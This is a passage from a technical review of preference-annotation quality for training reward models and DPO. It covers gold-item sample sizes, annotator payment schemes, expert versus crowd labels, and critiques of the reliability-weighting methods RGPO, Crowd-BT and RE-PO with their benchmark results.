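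The published dataset has a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter, but the filter is probably responsible for much of the agreement. The previous dataset in the series, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a kappa of 0.88 after similar filtering. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the removed annotations back into HelpSteer2 and found a kappa of only 0.39. The comparison is not exact, because they calculated preferences from separate helpfulness scores. The kappa for MultiPref was 0.27.

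Much of the disagreement that such filters remove does not come from annotators' mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disagreements from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and found that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of them. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample. An annotator who likes short answers would do badly on an agreement test in a group that likes long ones, even without misreading anything.

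Other recent projects also remove labels instead of weighting them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. *UniSRM* (2026), on a reward model for speech, gave annotators a qualification test with gold items and later excluded those who kept failing such items or always chose the left-hand sample. It then kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed and their choice matched a label from Google's Gemini model.

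### The number of gold items needed

A rater's score on gold items estimates their true accuracy, p, from a sample. With n items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rater who is 70% accurate, 20 items give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, as large as the gap between that rater and one who is 80% accurate.

To tell the two apart, a company can set a cutoff between them that gives both the same chance of landing on the wrong side. With the usual normal approximation, the required number of items is

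n = [z × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.7)]²,

where z depends on the chance of error. For an error of 5%, z is 1.645.

| Chance of misclassifying either rater | Gold items needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 52 |
| 10% | 121 |
| 5% | 200 |
| 1% | 400 |

A test needs only about 25 items to distinguish a rater who is 80% accurate from someone who clicks at random, at the 5% significance level, because the gap in accuracy is three times as wide. A short test can therefore catch random clicking but cannot rank competent annotators.

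Very easy test items may reveal little about a rater's reliability. *PlaylistEval* (2026) made 10% of its tasks trivial questions and planned to discard the ratings of anyone who failed one. The annotators passed all 40 checks, so the checks excluded nobody.

Collecting 200 gold answers from one annotator can take weeks. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which built a dataset of 64,390 pairs of videos, used hidden test pairs for 5% of the work and dropped all data from annotators who failed. At that rate, an annotator has to label 4,000 pairs to answer 200 gold items, which takes four weeks at 1,000 labels a week. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from number-estimation tasks that the number of gold items should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker gives, which is only 32 for 1,000 labels. It also warns that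 workers recognise and flag gold items when a small pool keeps repeating.

The calculation also assumes that every gold answer is correct. If 10% are wrong and those errors are independent of the rater's, an 80% rater will match the gold answers 74% of the time and a 70% rater 66% of the time. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and the number of items needed at the 5% level rises from 200 to about 350.

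A preference question may have no correct answer. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator takes a share η of the pairs seriously and chooses at random on the rest. Suppose a company wants to distinguish an annotator with η = 0.95 from one with η = 0.8. If the better response is obvious in every test pair, the two annotators will match an expert's answers 97.5% and 90% of the time, and about 100 pairs are enough to tell them apart at the 5% level. If the pairs are closer, so that a serious annotator and the expert would each choose the more popular response only three times in four, the match rates fall to 61.9% and 60%, and the company would need about 7,300 pairs.

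Liu and colleagues calculated how many checked labels per annotator the best possible test would need to reach a reasonable error rate on four real datasets. The minimum was 100 to 500 for three of them and far lower for the fourth, Skywork, because most of its preferences were clear. The researchers point out that a company that can afford to have experts check hundreds of labels per annotator could hire the experts to do the labelling.

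In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), much of the same team, looked for better gold items. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred items that have clear answers and look like ordinary work. As candidates, they take the pairs on which an existing reward model's predictions are most certain, and they suggest that experts then check them. On most of six datasets, the reward model matched the human label for more than 90% of the 10% of pairs it was most certain about.

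A test with 90 annotators on the recruitment site Prolific compared realistic items with instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who answered all the gold items correctly were also more accurate on the other pairs than those who missed at least one. This gap was larger with the realistic items, which makes them the better test. However, choosing them with a reward model favours annotators who share the preferences that model has already learned.

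*Users as Annotators* (2025) estimates the quality of ordinary users as raters without using expert answers. It shows them one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and looks at which they choose. The weaker model will sometimes give the better response, so each pair is a noisy gold item, but a company can produce such pairs at almost no cost.

### Paying for accuracy

A common contract pays a base wage plus a bonus for passing a test. Suppose an annotator gets $50 for answering at least 75 of 100 gold items correctly. An annotator who is 70% accurate has about a 16% chance of getting the bonus, and one who is 80% accurate has about a 91% chance. Improving from 70% to 80% therefore adds about $37 to the expected bonus, but improving from 80% to 90% adds only about $4. An annotator who knows the rule has little reason to improve much beyond the cutoff.

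A linear contract, which pays in proportion to measured quality, rewards both improvements equally. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal case where the company can observe an annotator's quality directly. The company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for linear pay, where n is the number of checked labels. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss to about 44% of its earlier size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. These results apply for large n and assume that annotators adjust their effort precisely to the contract.

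*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), citing earlier work by Bastani and Cachon, explains that AI assistance can make paying for accuracy very expensive. Suppose that judging a pair carefully takes effort that an annotator values at 50 cents and raises accuracy from 50% to 80%. The company must pay at least $1.67 per correct answer to make the effort worthwhile (0.50 / 0.30). If the annotator can copy an AI suggestion that is right 95% of the time, and careful work raises this only to 97%, the minimum payment rises to $25 per correct answer (0.50 / 0.02). The 2026 paper proposes a payment rule designed to avoid this problem.

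Projects differ on whether annotators should use AI. HelpSteer3-Preference prohibited it, and its vendors took steps to enforce the ban. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with AI tools curated preference data better than people working without them, particularly where a tool could verify the facts. But when annotators follow the same AI suggestion, their agreement is not independent evidence that they are right.

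Payment rules can also account for pairs that an annotator can't judge. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes a rule that lets workers skip questions. Each correct answer to a gold question multiplies the final payment, while each skipped gold question reduces it. For tasks without gold answers, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods that pay people based on how their answers relate to other people's. The classroom reward for "surprisingly common" grades is a method of the same kind.

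### Substitutes for the grader's own mark

Credentials are the easiest substitute to obtain. MultiPref can be used to test them, because each pair has labels from two ordinary annotators and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. On 2,885 pairs, the labels agreed within each group, but the experts' label still differed from the ordinary annotators' on 23.6% of these, including 9.2% where the two groups chose opposite winners.

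Expertise changes the labels, but these figures don't show whose labels are better. A degree also doesn't guarantee agreement with another expert. When Jha used the labels to rank six AI models, the differences mostly averaged out and both groups produced the same order. A reward model, however, learns from individual pairs, so the differences could still affect it. Three AI judges agreed with the ordinary annotators 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts, which suggests that gold items chosen with an AI model could favour ordinary annotators' tastes.

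Experts and ordinary annotators can agree much more closely when the task has a definition to apply. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, one expert relabelled 120 items and matched the majority of ordinary annotators on 88.3% of them, and on 96.3% of those where the annotators were unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.65 compared with 0.47), as one would expect from someone applying the same standard more carefully.

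*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid experts $250 an hour, about 30 times the average of $8.23 that Mechanical Turk workers earned in *PlaylistEval*. If 31 ordinary annotators are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 87% of the time. When judging takes everyone equally long, one expert costs about as much as 31 annotators at the Mechanical Turk rate, so the expert would have to be right more than 87% of the time to be worth the price. On a difficult proof, however, many of the 31 could miss the same flaw, as the Hamburg students did.

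An annotator may be an expert in one subject but only average in another, so a single weight per person is too crude. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's knowledge allows them to judge. In a test where unreliable feedback was likely, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

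A test on the task itself is closer to what a weight should measure. Likewise, in the philosophy course, quiz marks made better weights than peer grades. But the test has to resemble the work, because students' skill at grading articles barely carried over to grading code.

The annotator's own written answers are the nearest equivalent of a student's submission. OpenAI's score for annotators' answers to sensitive prompts could replace the grader's own score in PG3's formula. But homework marks predicted grading accuracy poorly in Hamburg, and an annotator may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. *OSReward* (2026) had six computer science graduate students judge AI systems that operate computers. The annotators first tried the software themselves, which is more direct experience than writing answers, and then wrote down their reasons for each verdict. Three of them judged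 each case independently, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. A reviewer can grade written reasons even when the preference itself has no right answer.

### Language models as peers

Language models that judge each other's responses are peer graders, like students. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) adapted PeerRank by weighting each model's vote in proportion to its own win rate, rescaled so that the weakest model gets zero weight. OpenAI's GPT-4 received 48.8% of the weight and Anthropic's Claude 37.7%. The weighted vote matched human preferences in 67.3% of comparisons, compared with 64.3% for GPT-4 alone, but part of that gain comes from using several judges. In a separate test on 80 questions, GPT-4 alone matched the human choice 28 times, all the judges with equal weights 35 times, and the weighted judges 37 times, so weighting added only two matches. *PiCO* (Ning, Yang and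 colleagues, 2024) instead chooses weights that correlate as strongly as possible with the models' resulting scores, and removes the lowest-scoring 60% of judges step by step. It also tested PRD with 15 models on three datasets, where PRD's rankings scored better than unweighted voting on a measure of disorder relative to the human ranking. That measure is a weak test by itself, because a completely reversed ranking would also get a perfect score. Weighting judges by their own scores is probably more useful here than in most classrooms, because these models differed so much in ability, whereas the students' peer grades in the philosophy course were nearly all alike.

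## Estimating annotator reliability from overlapping preference labels

When several annotators judge the same pair of responses, a company can estimate each annotator's reliability from their agreement, as the classroom rules do for students. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) (Huang et al., 2026) is the most direct attempt to do this with preference labels. It fits the Dawid–Skene model to the votes, drops the pairs that come out as ties, and weights the remaining pairs differently in training.

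Huang and colleagues combined RGPO, which does not train a reward model, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO omits the reference model that DPO uses for comparison, and IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one.

### MultiPref and the HelpSteer2 disagreement set

The method needs overlapping labels, and few public preference datasets keep each annotator's labels. Huang and colleagues used two that do. The first, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs, 227 annotators and four labels per pair. Annotators could choose a tie, and they also recorded their confidence.

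The second dataset comes from HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA first published with only one combined score per response. Zhang and colleagues later released the individual annotations for 11,824 pairs, including pairs that NVIDIA had removed because annotators disagreed too much. Annotators had scored each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so Huang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two scores as that annotator's preference.

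Equal scores become a tie, although the annotator may still have preferred one response. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected direct comparisons of the same responses. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where no annotator expressed more than a slight preference.

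### From votes to a weighted loss

RGPO has six steps:

1. Turn each label into a vote for response A, a tie or response B.
2. Use EM to estimate how common each of the three true categories is, along with a three-by-three confusion matrix for each annotator.
3. Set an annotator's reliability to the average of the matrix's diagonal, which holds the probabilities of a correct vote when A is better, when the responses are tied and when B is better.
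4. Find the most probable category for each pair, and drop the pair if that category is a tie.
5. For each remaining pair, ignore the tie votes and add up the reliabilities of the annotators on each side. If one side has a share p of the total, then consistency = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).
6. Multiply the pair's loss by ½ × [1 + tanh(consistency / λ)], where λ is normally 1.

Step 5 defines consistency as one minus the entropy of the vote, so it is 1 when all the votes agree and 0 when the two sides have equal reliability. In step 6, tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the weight is never below 0.5.

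Unlike the classroom agreement weights, the reliability score doesn't make lazy raters look reliable for choosing a safe guess, provided that EM has found the true categories. An annotator who votes without reading has the same three probabilities in every row of the matrix, so the diagonal adds up to 1 and the score is exactly 1/3, whether the annotator clicks at random or always chooses A. The EM step ignores this annotator's votes because they are equally likely whatever the true category, but step 5 still counts them. The average reliability in MultiPref is 0.646, so a random clicker has about half as much influence on the loss weight as a typical annotator.

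Accuracy on ties makes up a third of the reliability score, although RGPO drops tied pairs before training. An annotator who always recognises the better response but never votes for a tie has diagonal entries of 1, 0 and 1, and so scores 0.67. An annotator who is right 75% of the time in every category scores 0.75, even though their votes on the pairs kept for training are less accurate.

EM can also infer a tie when nobody voted for one. Suppose the three categories are equally common and four annotators vote with the same probabilities. When one response is better, they choose it 70% of the time, the other response 20% and a tie 10%. When the responses are tied, they choose each response 40% of the time and a tie 20%. The table shows the probability of each category after four votes.

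| Votes | A is better | Tie | B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for A, one for B | 69% | 26% | 6% |
| Two for A, two for B | 30% | 40% | 30% |

RGPO would keep the first pair and drop the second. The "tie" category can therefore include both pairs of equally good responses and pairs on which annotators have strong but opposite preferences.

The reliabilities have little effect on the loss weight. Suppose three annotators have reliabilities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, and the most reliable one disagrees with the other two. The dissenter has 0.7 / 1.95 = 36% of the total reliability, which gives a consistency of 0.058 and a weight of 0.53. If the least reliable annotator dissented instead, the weight would be 0.55. If all three were equally reliable, the dissenter would have 33% of the total and the weight would be 0.54.

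The number of dissenters affects a pair's weight much more than differences in the annotators' reliability scores do. A unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88. With four equally reliable annotators, one dissenter reduces this to 0.59, and an even split reduces it to 0.50. Most MultiPref annotators have scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Within that range, the weight with one dissenter varies from 0.53, when an annotator at 0.8 disagrees with three at 0.5, to 0.66, when an annotator at 0.5 disagrees with three at 0.8.

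### Results with Llama and Qwen

Huang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested them on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 everyday instructions, and on Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult ones. In both tests, an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. The table gives the percentage of wins without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

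| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
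| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

RGPO raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons, including those using AlpacaEval's uncorrected win rate. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the increases as statistically significant. All four decreases were with Qwen, and the largest was from 78.2% to 77.1% on Arena-Hard after DPO on MultiPref.

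The average change was 1.1 percentage points with DPO and IPO and 8.3 points with SimPO. Many of the large SimPO gains only made up for losses that SimPO training had caused. SimPO training on HelpSteer2 reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO raised it to 26.1%. Qwen's scores after the same training also stayed well below those of the untrained model, so in these two cases skipping the training would have been better than improving the labels.

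The settings list a single random seed. A significance test over benchmark questions doesn't show how much the scores would change if the same training were run again, which matters when most gains are only a point or two.

### Weighting or dropping contested pairs

RGPO changes both the training pairs and their weights, and Huang and colleagues tested the two changes separately. They also tried other values of λ and a version that uses the consistency directly as the weight. The table combines these results for Llama with DPO on MultiPref. The weights shown are for four equally reliable annotators.

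| Training pairs | Weight at 2–2 | Weight at 3–1 | Weight at 4–0 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From equal votes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| From equal votes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| From EM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
| From EM, λ = 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 39.08 | 45.20 |
| From EM, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 38.30 | 46.60 |
| From EM, λ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 36.07 | 44.40 |
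| From EM, consistency as weight | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 35.54 | – |

Weights alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 0.2 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 1.2. Using the EM pairs without weights produced 70% of RGPO's full gain on AlpacaEval and 59% on Arena-Hard.

Stronger weighting did not add to this gain either. The best AlpacaEval score came from λ = 3, which treats contested and unanimous pairs most alike. Using the consistency directly as the weight removed the whole gain, but it also reduced the total weight, which weakened the training. Between λ = 1 and λ = 3, the scores rose and fell without a clear trend, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance.

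EM can pick a different response as the better one than equal voting does, and it classifies far more pairs as ties. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO dropped 1,753 more pairs than the baseline and trained on 19% fewer. The smaller training set explains why training took about 19% less time, which Huang and colleagues present as a benefit of cleaner supervision.

RGPO keeps some contested pairs. In one of its published examples, two annotators preferred one list of ways to keep food warm and two preferred the other, and RGPO selected the first list. The choice in such ties depends entirely on the estimated confusion matrices and how common each category is.

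Showing that the reliability estimates matter would require a control that drops the same number of contested pairs without using the estimates, for example by choosing the pairs with the most evenly split raw votes. None of the published comparisons does this. The closest one removes votes that annotators themselves marked as "not confident" or "random guess". These were only 1,712 of 41,844 votes, or 4%, and a pair that lost one vote usually still had three others.

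The confidence filter raised the Arena-Hard score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain. It raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.6% to 36.1%, compared with 38.3% for RGPO. Huang and colleagues conclude that RGPO does more than remove low-confidence labels. That is true, but the result doesn't show whether using reliability estimates works better than dropping the pairs with the most disagreement.

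A second control should drop the same number of pairs at random. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, made this comparison for a different task, detecting sexist posts. They turned each post into a preference pair, with the annotators' majority label as the chosen response and the opposite label as the rejected one. One dataset had six annotators per post. After DPO on half of its training posts, selected mainly for high agreement, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.819, where 1 is perfect classification. After DPO on a random half, it had a score of 0.814, and the difference was not significant.

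Selecting by agreement gave no significant benefit in any of five such comparisons, across two datasets and three models. Giving extra weight to posts with high agreement did not significantly improve GPT-4o either. A small Llama model trained on only 554 posts did worse when the posts were unanimous than when they were a random sample (0.512 compared with 0.543). Training GPT-4o only on posts with a three-to-three split, however, reduced its score to 0.653, from 0.724 before training.

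These results suggest that contested pairs do little harm when the training data also includes enough clear ones. Removing the contested pairs may therefore not help, and part of RGPO's gain could come from EM choosing better winners. But the experiment cannot replace the missing control on MultiPref, because annotators in sexism detection answer the same yes-or-no question about every post, while preference pairs cover many subjects and kinds of quality.

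A comparison between RGPO and an equal-vote baseline may also depend on how the baseline resolves split votes. Jha compared majority labels from MultiPref's experts and ordinary annotators under several rules for resolving splits. The two groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of all pairs, depending on the rule.

### HelpSteer2 without annotator identities

The HelpSteer2 data do not identify who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues used an annotation's position in the list as a substitute for the annotator's identity. They assigned the first label for every pair to "annotator 0", the second to "annotator 1", and so on up to six. They then estimated a reliability for each position, and the estimates ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

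*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 people worked on the original dataset. Each position therefore mixes labels from many annotators, and RGPO assigns the same reliability to careful and careless annotators who share a position.

Huang and colleagues argue that the positions still carry useful information because their scoring patterns differ. The first three positions have higher average scores with less variation, and the fourth and fifth have larger gaps between the two responses. But the way NVIDIA collected the data could alone produce such differences. Three people first rated each response, and two more joined only if the first three disagreed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. If the list follows the order of collection, the fourth and fifth positions contain mostly difficult or divisive cases, and their estimated reliability would reflect the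 difficulty of those pairs rather than the reliability of the raters.

RGPO nevertheless improved most scores on HelpSteer2, including a significant rise from 28.8% to 31.8% for Llama with DPO on AlpacaEval. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the positions work as substitutes. A simpler explanation is that the gain doesn't depend on knowing which annotators are reliable. The share of ties rose from 12% to 32%, even more than on MultiPref, so RGPO trained on 23% fewer pairs than the baseline. Shuffling the annotator names in MultiPref and rerunning RGPO would test this explanation, because if the gain survived, individual reliability could not be its cause.

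Even with real identities, the estimates would be less certain than for MultiPref, because each of the 1,000 people would have judged only about 40 pairs, given an average of 3.41 annotators per pair. NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, did know who the annotators were and removed annotations from people whose agreement with others was consistently low.

### Annotators with few labels

MultiPref has real annotator identities and an average of 184 labels per annotator, but some people gave far fewer. Huang and colleagues found a long tail of reliability scores below 0.4 and traced it mainly to annotators with very few labels. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates annotators' reliability on MultiPref with an EM-style method and also reports a reliable majority and a tail of annotators with low weights. This agreement doesn't show that the annotators in the tail are careless, because both methods rely on the same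 small samples.

A confusion matrix needs more data than a single accuracy figure because each row uses only the pairs in one category. Suppose an annotator has judged 20 pairs, with A better in ten, B better in five, and five ties. If the annotator's true probabilities of a correct vote in these categories are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, the reliability is their average, 0.67. Even if the true categories were known, an estimate of reliability from these 20 pairs would have a standard error of 0.10, a third of the width of the range that contains most MultiPref annotators' reliabilities. With 184 labels in the same proportions, the standard error would be 0.03.

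Small samples can also produce probabilities of exactly zero. If an annotator has never voted for B on a pair where EM currently estimates that A is better, the estimated probability of that mistake is zero. EM multiplies the probabilities of all the votes, so a vote for B from this annotator would rule out A, whatever the other three annotators chose. A prior like the one in PG1 would prevent this, but RGPO's published formulas include none. One simple option is to start every matrix with a few imaginary votes that follow the average annotator's pattern.

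The damage is limited because an annotator with few labels affects few pairs. The problem would be greater in a dataset such as HelpSteer2, where most annotators contribute only a few dozen labels.

### Using the method for a reward model

The first four steps of RGPO produce preference pairs, which a company could also use to train a reward model. The weight from the last step would multiply each pair's loss, as it does in DPO.

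Results with DPO don't show how much this would help. *HelpSteer2-Preference* tested a similar multiplier in both settings, based on how strongly annotators preferred the chosen response, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". It raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 test pairs, from 91.5% to 92.7%. The gains came mainly from safety and difficult chat questions, while accuracy on reasoning fell from 97.9% to 96.0%. With DPO, the same multiplier raised the Arena-Hard score only from 52.8% to 52.9%. The multiplier partly reflects agreement, since an average of 3 requires nearly everyone to choose "much better", but it doesn't measure any annotator's reliability.

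A fair test would also need to compare reliability estimates with a strong baseline, the majority label. The estimates would have to improve on it to justify the extra work. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models either on one majority label per pair or on all the individual labels. The models trained on majority labels predicted individual annotators' choices slightly more accurately, at 66.3% versus 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% versus 67.8% on HelpSteer2.

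The weight also leaves out information that EM has calculated, because RGPO keeps only the most probable category. A pair with a weight of 0.5 still pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. A reward model could instead use the probabilities as its target. In the earlier example with three votes for A and one for B, the probabilities were 69% for A, 26% for a tie and 6% for B. Counting a tie as half a win for each response gives A a target of about 82%, which corresponds to a lead of 1.5 points in reward. An even split would give a target of 50% and no lead, so the company could keep such pairs in the training data without picking a winner.

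## Estimating reliability when each comparison has one label

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, which rules out methods such as RGPO that need several raters to label the same pair. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a dataset, with 13,952 comparisons between 1,271 arguments. It has no agreement figures because only one crowd worker judged each pair.

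A label can still conflict with labels on other pairs. If one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, at least one of them has made a mistake. Each argument in that dataset appears in about 22 comparisons, which produces many such chains. A response in a preference dataset often appears in just one pair, so its label can't be checked this way. Instead, the model being trained learns from other pairs what people tend to prefer, and its prediction for this pair is used in place of a second rater's label.

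### Crowd-BT

The later methods build on Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed for ranking a fixed set of items. It gives each rater k a probability η of reporting the true preference:

P(rater k reports A over B) = η × σ(score of A − score of B) + (1 − η) × σ(score of B − score of A).

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities over all labels, and fitting the model means searching for the scores and values of η that maximise it. An η of 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and an η below 0.5 turns a vote for A into evidence for B. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that when η is 0.5, a rater's labels add only a constant to the log-likelihood, so they don't affect the ranking.

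Crowd-BT's η and Raman and Joachims' steepness multiplier lead to different predictions when the choice is obvious. A rater with η = 0.8 and a rater with a multiplier of 0.57 both choose the better item 64% of the time when the scores differ by 1. When the scores differ by 5, the first rater still chooses correctly only 80% of the time, and the second 95%. Crowd-BT therefore suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button, while the multiplier suits raters who struggle with close calls.

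Fitting alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the values of η. It can settle on a poor solution, so Chen and colleagues recommend starting every rater at η = 1. They also give each item one win and one loss against an invented item, because an item that had won all its comparisons would otherwise get an infinite score.

In a simulation, 100 raters with an average η of 0.67 gave 4,000 labels on 100 items. The table shows the share of item pairs that each model ordered correctly.

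| How the labels were spread | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, 1 label each | 84.9% | 95.5% |
| 400 pairs, 10 labels each | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| 200 pairs, 20 labels each | 74.5% | 79.3% |

Collecting one label per pair gave the best ranking and barely reduced the accuracy of the reliability estimates. Their correlation with the true values was 0.96 with one label per pair and 0.97 with twenty. But each item appeared in 80 comparisons on average, so its score could be estimated well even though each pair had only one label.

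The gain was much smaller with real people. Chen and colleagues asked 624 annotators which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents. Bradley–Terry ordered 68.2% of pairs correctly according to the documents' official reading levels, compared with 68.6% for a version with a steepness term for each annotator and 69.8% for Crowd-BT. Most of the annotators were good, which left less to correct. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfect, but many of those estimates probably reflect small samples, since annotators gave only about 20 labels each.

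### How RE-PO uses the model's opinion

*RE-PO*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, replaces Crowd-BT's list of item scores with the AI system that DPO is training. Every annotator starts with a reliability η of 0.9. For each batch of labels, the method then takes four steps:

1. Calculate p, the probability that the current model gives to the reported preference. With DPO this is σ(implicit reward of the chosen response − implicit reward of the rejected one).
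2. Calculate the confidence that the label is correct (the E-step): w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
3. Update the model with the loss −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p), which treats the label as correct with probability w (the M-step for the model).
4. Set each annotator's reliability to the average confidence in that annotator's labels (the M-step for reliabilities). In practice, η moves a tenth of the way towards the average for the current batch.

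In the E-step, the odds that a label is correct are p/(1 − p) times η/(1 − η), so the model is equivalent to a second rater whose accuracy on this pair is p. Suppose the model gives a reported preference a probability of 0.3. If the annotator's reliability is 0.95, the label is 89% likely to be correct. At a reliability of 0.65, this falls to 44%. If nobody recorded which annotator gave the label, the method would have to use the average reliability of 0.8 and would give a 63% probability that the label is correct in both cases.

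Under *RE-PO*'s formulas, a label with very low confidence still pushes the model slightly towards what the annotator reported, provided the annotator's η is above 0.5. The label moves the gap in implicit reward in proportion to w − p, and w is always larger than p when η is above 0.5. With p = 0.02 and η = 0.9, the push is 0.14, compared with 0.98 in plain DPO. *RE-PO* describes such labels as reversing the direction of training, but that happens only when the annotator's η is below 0.5.

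The paper also applies the method to three other training losses, IPO, SimPO and CPO. It turns each loss into a probability by comparing its value for the reported preference with its value for the opposite one. With DPO, this gives the original formula. IPO uses a squared error, but the squares cancel and leave a logistic formula like DPO's. Comparing IPO with its RE-PO version therefore tests a different loss as well as the confidence weights, so the DPO comparison is a cleaner test of the weights.

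### What the guarantee covers

*RE-PO* proves that the reliability updates converge to each annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes

- a model that already gives the true probability of every preference
- unlimited data, with the full dataset used in every update
- at least some pairs on which that probability is not exactly 50%.

Under these conditions, someone who knows the true preference probabilities can work out how often an annotator reports the opposite preference. This result doesn't show that the model becomes accurate while it learns from the same annotators.

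In practice the starting value does matter. On MultiPref, raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the main group of estimated reliabilities closer to 1. Based on the formulas, this may be because the model can't predict some pairs. For those pairs, p is 0.5 and w equals η, so averaging the confidences returns the old reliability and leaves the starting value in place.

### RE-PO's results

The main experiments used two datasets that do not record separate annotators. Both were built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-generated feedback. *RE-PO* treated all the labels in each dataset as coming from one annotator, so it did not estimate individual annotators' reliability. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Label smoothing is a simple alternative that assigns every label the same fixed probability of being wrong.

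| Loss | Mistral-7B: plain | Smoothing | RE-PO | Llama-3-8B: plain | Smoothing | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beat the plain loss in all eight cases, by 1.3 to 7.0 points, and beat label smoothing in six. The largest gain, with DPO on Mistral, depends on the settings. A starting reliability of 0.9 gave 35.5%, while 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 all gave about 31%. Changing how fast the reliabilities are updated gave scores between 30.1% and 33.4%. All of these scores are above plain DPO's 28.5%, but the score at 0.9 is well above those at 0.75 and 0.99, which suggests that chance contributed to the seven-point gain.

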